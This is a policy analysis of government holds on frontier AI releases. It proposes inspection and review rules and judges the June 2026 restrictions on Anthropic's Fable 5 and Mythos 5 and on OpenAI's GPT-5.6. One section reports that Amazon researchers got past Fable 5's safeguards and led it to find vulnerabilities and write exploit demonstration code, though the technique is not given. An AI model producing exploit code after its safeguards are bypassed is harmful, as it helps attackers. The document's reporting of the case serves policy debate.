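An international agreement on AI could let one government demand a check of a model in another country while the model stayed on sale. The government would have to name the model and the suspected danger. Testers from third countries could then run agreed tests on the developer's own computers without seeing the model's files. Like chemical inspectors who report only whether a substance is present, they could report only whether the model had exceeded a danger threshold.

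The developer would have to record a cryptographic hash of the model on the day it received notice, so that it couldn't substitute a weaker version before the testers arrived. The hash would serve the same purpose as the record of vehicles leaving a chemical site. It wouldn't reveal a second model that the developer had kept secret. Finding one would require searching data centres, which governments would resist much more strongly.

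A week might be enough to test for one named danger if the testers had prepared their software in advance. If they needed longer, they could ask a neutral panel for one extension, but they would have to show what they had found. A hold would begin only if they confirmed the danger, so a falsely accused developer would lose staff time but no sales.

The vote to stop frivolous requests would be harder to copy. Only a few countries have frontier developers, and in an agreement between the United States and China alone, nobody would be left to vote once the accuser and the accused stepped aside. The two governments would need to choose neutral panel members before any dispute began. They could also limit each side to, say, two requests a year and allow a third only if the panel agreed.

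### Remedies and the national security exception

Most trade agreements let governments set aside their commitments for national security reasons. GATT lets a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges can check whether a real emergency exists. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing.

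An AI agreement will probably need a similar exception, because some dangers can't be explained in public without helping attackers. But a broad exception would weaken each of the main remedies.

A reviewer could publish separate waiting times for domestic and foreign developers. Suppose it handles 37 models a year, seven of them foreign, and the three longest waits all involve foreign models. If nationality made no difference, this would happen only about once in 222 years. The pattern could still have an innocent cause, such as incomplete submissions, but the reviewer would have to explain it. If the government could leave out cases for security reasons, it could hide the pattern by removing those three, so it should have to count such cases even when it can't describe them.

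A rule can apply to everyone on paper and still hurt mainly foreign companies. France made every imported video recorder clear customs in Poitiers, and a government could similarly require all developers to bring their models to a secure building in its capital, with staff who hold that government's security clearances. A useful promise of equal treatment would cover waiting times, testers and access to appeals as well as the wording of the rules. A security exception allows officials to treat a developer differently because of its nationality. This is sometimes justified, because a developer poses an extra risk if its home government could order it to hide a model's dangerous ability.

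Under mutual recognition, countries could accept one another's test results and repeat only a sample of the tests. If the second country needed five days for this, two consecutive 30-day reviews would be cut from 60 days in total to 35. Each country would have to trust the other not to go easy on its own developers, so the sample should include some tests that the home reviewer didn't choose. Secrecy makes mutual recognition harder, because a foreign reviewer can't rely on an American result without knowing what the classified tests measured.

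**Reciprocal limits.** Two governments could each promise to review the other's models within 30 days. If one took 50 days, the other could add 20 days to its review of one of that country's models. The threat might deter delay, but carrying it out would punish a developer that had done nothing wrong, and users in both countries would wait longer. Any honest extension could also become a diplomatic dispute. A milder response would be to suspend the late country's right to mutual recognition until its reviewer was back on schedule. If either government could excuse a delay by calling it a security matter, the other would probably do the same.

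The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better model for a security exception. An inspected government may take measures to protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it restricts the inspectors' access, it must try to answer their concern by other means.

AI review rules could require a government that claimed the security exception to show its evidence to a small panel with security clearances, including members from a country that both sides accept. The hold would end after 15 days unless the panel agreed that the government had a real security reason. The government would also have to publish the date and length of every hold, even if the reasons stayed secret. Large powers may refuse to let foreigners see such evidence. A domestic court could then check it instead, though a foreign developer would have less reason to trust the court.

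## Judging a hold: the restrictions of June 2026 on Anthropic and OpenAI

Officials will cite safety as the reason for a hold whatever their motive, so anyone judging it needs signs that outsiders can check. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from two leading developers within two weeks, and there is enough public information about both cases to try out a test based on such signs.

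### Seven things to check

| Criterion | What a safety hold should have | An innocent reason for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ground | A named flaw or ability, in writing, that testers can try to reproduce | The details would help attackers |
| Equal treatment | The same response to every model that can do the same thing | Only one model has reached the dangerous level |
| Notice | A warning, with time to answer | Criminals are already using the flaw |
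| Path to release | Written conditions that the developer can meet | Nobody yet knows how to fix the flaw |
| Length | An end date soon after the fix works | The fix also needs testing |
| Independent reviewer | A tester with nothing to gain from the result | Only one agency has the skills or the clearances |
| Who gained | No benefit to those who sought or imposed the hold | Almost any hold on a leading developer helps its rivals |

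A competitor's gain is weak evidence that a hold is strategic. Suppose that one hold in five is strategic, and that rivals gain from all of the strategic holds and 90% of the honest ones. Learning that a rival gained then raises the chance that a hold is strategic from 20% to only 22%. Officials' failure to give a specific reason could be stronger evidence. If they give none in 80% of strategic holds and 20% of honest ones, that failure raises the chance from 20% to 50%.

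These percentages are invented. Adding up the failures as if they were unrelated would be a mistake, because a real emergency could explain both short notice and missing details. Officials may also impose a hold for safety and then prolong it to win concessions on something else.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*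 (Kahn, 2026).

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should get Claude Mythos Preview. They worsened again when officials, who had approved a list of 111 organisations, learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

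The main events, with times in US Eastern Time, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
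| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 15 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations have Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Just Security called the directive's breadth unprecedented.

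### What Amazon reported and what Anthropic changed

Amazon's researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

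Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If the old safeguards were already that strong, the flaw was probably a poor reason to withdraw the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Anthropic also ran the comparison with other models.

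Two outside experts who saw the evidence took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action, according to O'Brien. They may not have known about classified evidence, if there was any.

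### The officials' account

Officials say they tried to avoid using export controls. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5's release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. David Sacks said that when Amazon's warning arrived, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP.

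In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials also accused the company of dismissing their concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Officials gave two other reasons. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

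### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says it had no warning of a national security threat. It had told the government several times about the planned launch and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government had also helped to test the safeguards in the weeks before. The source said that on 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic take the models down within 90 minutes but didn't describe the threat.

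Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. The company argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

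A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with the company, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic evidently refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, and the main dispute is whether it also refused to repair them. Probably no one could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes. Anthropic could have paused access while it investigated, but it had little reason to do so if it believed the flaw was harmless and officials wouldn't explain why they disagreed.

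### Amazon as investor and competitor

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter was due to Anthropic. But Amazon also develops AI and sells access to models that compete with Claude. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that a setback for the leading developer wouldn't hurt Amazon much, because Amazon was behind in developing AI.

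The known facts don't suggest a plot. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company had promptly informed Anthropic of the flaw. Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Bessent. He told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details.

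Axios reported that at least five more companies contacted senior officials on 11 and 12 June, but didn't name them. Some may have been Anthropic's direct competitors. The disclosure rule suggested earlier for complainants would have made this clear immediately.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government let Mythos 5 return to some organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI at first limited access to about 20 partners at the government's request.

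OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI agreed to a short preview because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. The company assessed Sol as below its "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. In tests on Chrome and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of attacks but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

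CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release began on 9 July, after 13 days. Quartz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. The officials involved were Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

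### Applying the test to both holds

| Criterion | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ground | None in the directive | Concerns raised in private |
| Equal treatment | Doubtful | Mostly consistent with the officials' stated rule |
| Notice | A few hours at most | Before the launch |
| Path to release | Unclear and changing | No published conditions |
| Length | 18 days, only partly explained | 13 days, probably reasonable |
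| Independent reviewer | No | No |
| Who gained | Rivals, and officials seeking cooperation | Rivals, for a short time |

**Specific ground.** The directive to Anthropic contained no details, and officials described the flaw only verbally. The public learned of the other two reasons, Chinese access and unprepared government systems, from unnamed sources. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so a developer that doesn't know the real reason can't know what to fix. A better filter, for example, wouldn't prepare the government's systems. OpenAI at least heard the reviewers' concerns, although the government never published them.

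**Equal treatment.** Models that could reproduce Amazon's result stayed on sale. Officials answered this by saying no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That could justify treating Anthropic differently if they feared a similar trick would unlock more dangerous abilities. An official also told Axios that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration before release.

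Two weeks later, the government applied something like this rule to OpenAI, which reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. This counts against the theory that officials wanted only to punish Anthropic. The government still treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing an order backed by criminal penalties, but OpenAI's model wasn't yet on sale and the company agreed to wait. The reason the preview included Terra is less clear, because OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already available to everyone. One possible reason is that Terra and Luna also improved strongly on hacking tests.

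**Notice.** The short notice is harder to excuse because the NSA had concerns before the launch. If officials already thought the model might need export controls, they could have objected when Anthropic told them the release date. OpenAI showed the government its plans before launching, so it could limit the release without taking a product away from existing customers.

**Path to release.** In mid-June, officials were reportedly insisting that Anthropic build safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model can meet that condition, so enforcing it would have meant an indefinite ban. The final settlement required less, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Just Security suggested that the department could end speculation about its motives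 by publishing what the threat was, how to remove it and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions. OpenAI had no published conditions to meet either, though it expected to wait only weeks.

**Length.** Training and testing a filter could plausibly take much of the 18 days, but Anthropic hasn't published the date when the filter was ready. If it was ready on 20 June, the last ten days would need another explanation. Mythos 5 came back five days before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models. The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 was less than half the maximum in the executive order and in line with the one to three weeks that outside testers usually get.

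**Independent reviewer.** CAISI's researchers tested both companies' models, but cabinet members and White House officials decided when each model could return. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from holding back its competitors. It would need to give up its power over release decisions or leave those decisions to someone with no financial interest.

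Competitors stood to gain from both holds. OpenAI and Google could sell to Anthropic's customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back for eight days while most customers waited for GPT-5.6. The government also gained from the Anthropic hold. By 30 June, Anthropic had promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of computing power for government research. These are reasonable safety measures, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but officials were in a strong position to ask for more while Anthropic's best product was off the market.

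The GPT-5.6 hold looks like a poorly documented safety check. The Anthropic hold is harder to classify. It began with a real report from a credible tester and ended after a repair, as a safety hold should. But the government that ordered it was in an open dispute with the company. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved his department had been right to drop Anthropic. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

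The most likely explanation is that officials were truly alarmed but gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they trusted. That would make the hold a badly run safety measure, but the public evidence can't rule out a strategic motive. If officials had given a written reason and a list of conditions on 12 June, their motive would be much easier to judge.

### What the holds cost

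Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $127 million and $185 million a day. In the Ramp data cited earlier, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of customers' spending on Anthropic a month after its launch. If the same share applied to all its customers, 18 days without the model put between $250 million and $370 million of sales at risk, or 2% to 3% of the second quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to Opus 4.8.

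Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but the hold can't explain much of the slowdown, because Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third quarter. Lower prices alone reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also cites customers' dislike of several Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. A Financial Times article, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, reported that the restriction largely caused a setback in Anthropic's growth in June, from which it had since recovered.

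In the same article, Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, blames some of Fable 5's weak sales on data-retention rules that he says the administration imposed. But on 12 June Anthropic described keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days as its own policy, adopted to help it investigate jailbreaks. Unless the government later added stricter rules, sales lost because of data retention shouldn't be counted as a cost of the hold.

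A similar calculation for OpenAI gives a cost of about $370 million, which is probably too high. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% during the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, helped by GPT-5.6. The increase is worth about $28 million a day. The estimate assumes that all of it came from GPT-5.6 and that the hold delayed it by 13 days. But other products contributed, and OpenAI might have started with a limited release anyway.

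These estimates come to between $14 million and $28 million a day, several times the $4 million in the earlier invented example. However, they are sales before running costs, whereas the $4 million was what remained after those costs.

Other harms are harder to quantify. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and when Fable 5 returned, the new filter made it less useful for ordinary programming. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model, and politicians in France and Britain treated the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and seriously harm its reputation.

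### Whether CAISSI can be an independent reviewer

In October, the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, closer to those who decide on holds, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, before either of the June holds.

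In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The report, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also described an organisation with little protection from political pressure. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its findings on AI models, and in August Congress began asking why.

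Supporters of the closer relationship argue that it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the 17 reviewers estimated earlier could cost up to $29 million. The White House also has a legitimate need to hear about a dangerous model quickly.

But Cairncross took part in the decisions on both Anthropic and OpenAI. If he asks for a hold and the testers find that the flaw is minor, they would have to contradict someone they report to. Informal reporting makes this worse, because it may leave no record of any changes he asked for. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a test result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the results stay secret. Even CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards became public only because Anthropic published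 it.

Elected officials can keep the final decision on a hold without controlling the test results. CAISSI could send its findings to the developer and the deciding official at the same time. Within, say, 30 days of the end of each hold, it could publish a summary that leaves out anything that would help attackers. It could also log every contact with the White House about a model under review. If its director had a fixed term and the government could dismiss them only for misconduct or failure to do the job, they would find it easier to report that a model was safe to release when the White House wanted to hold it back.
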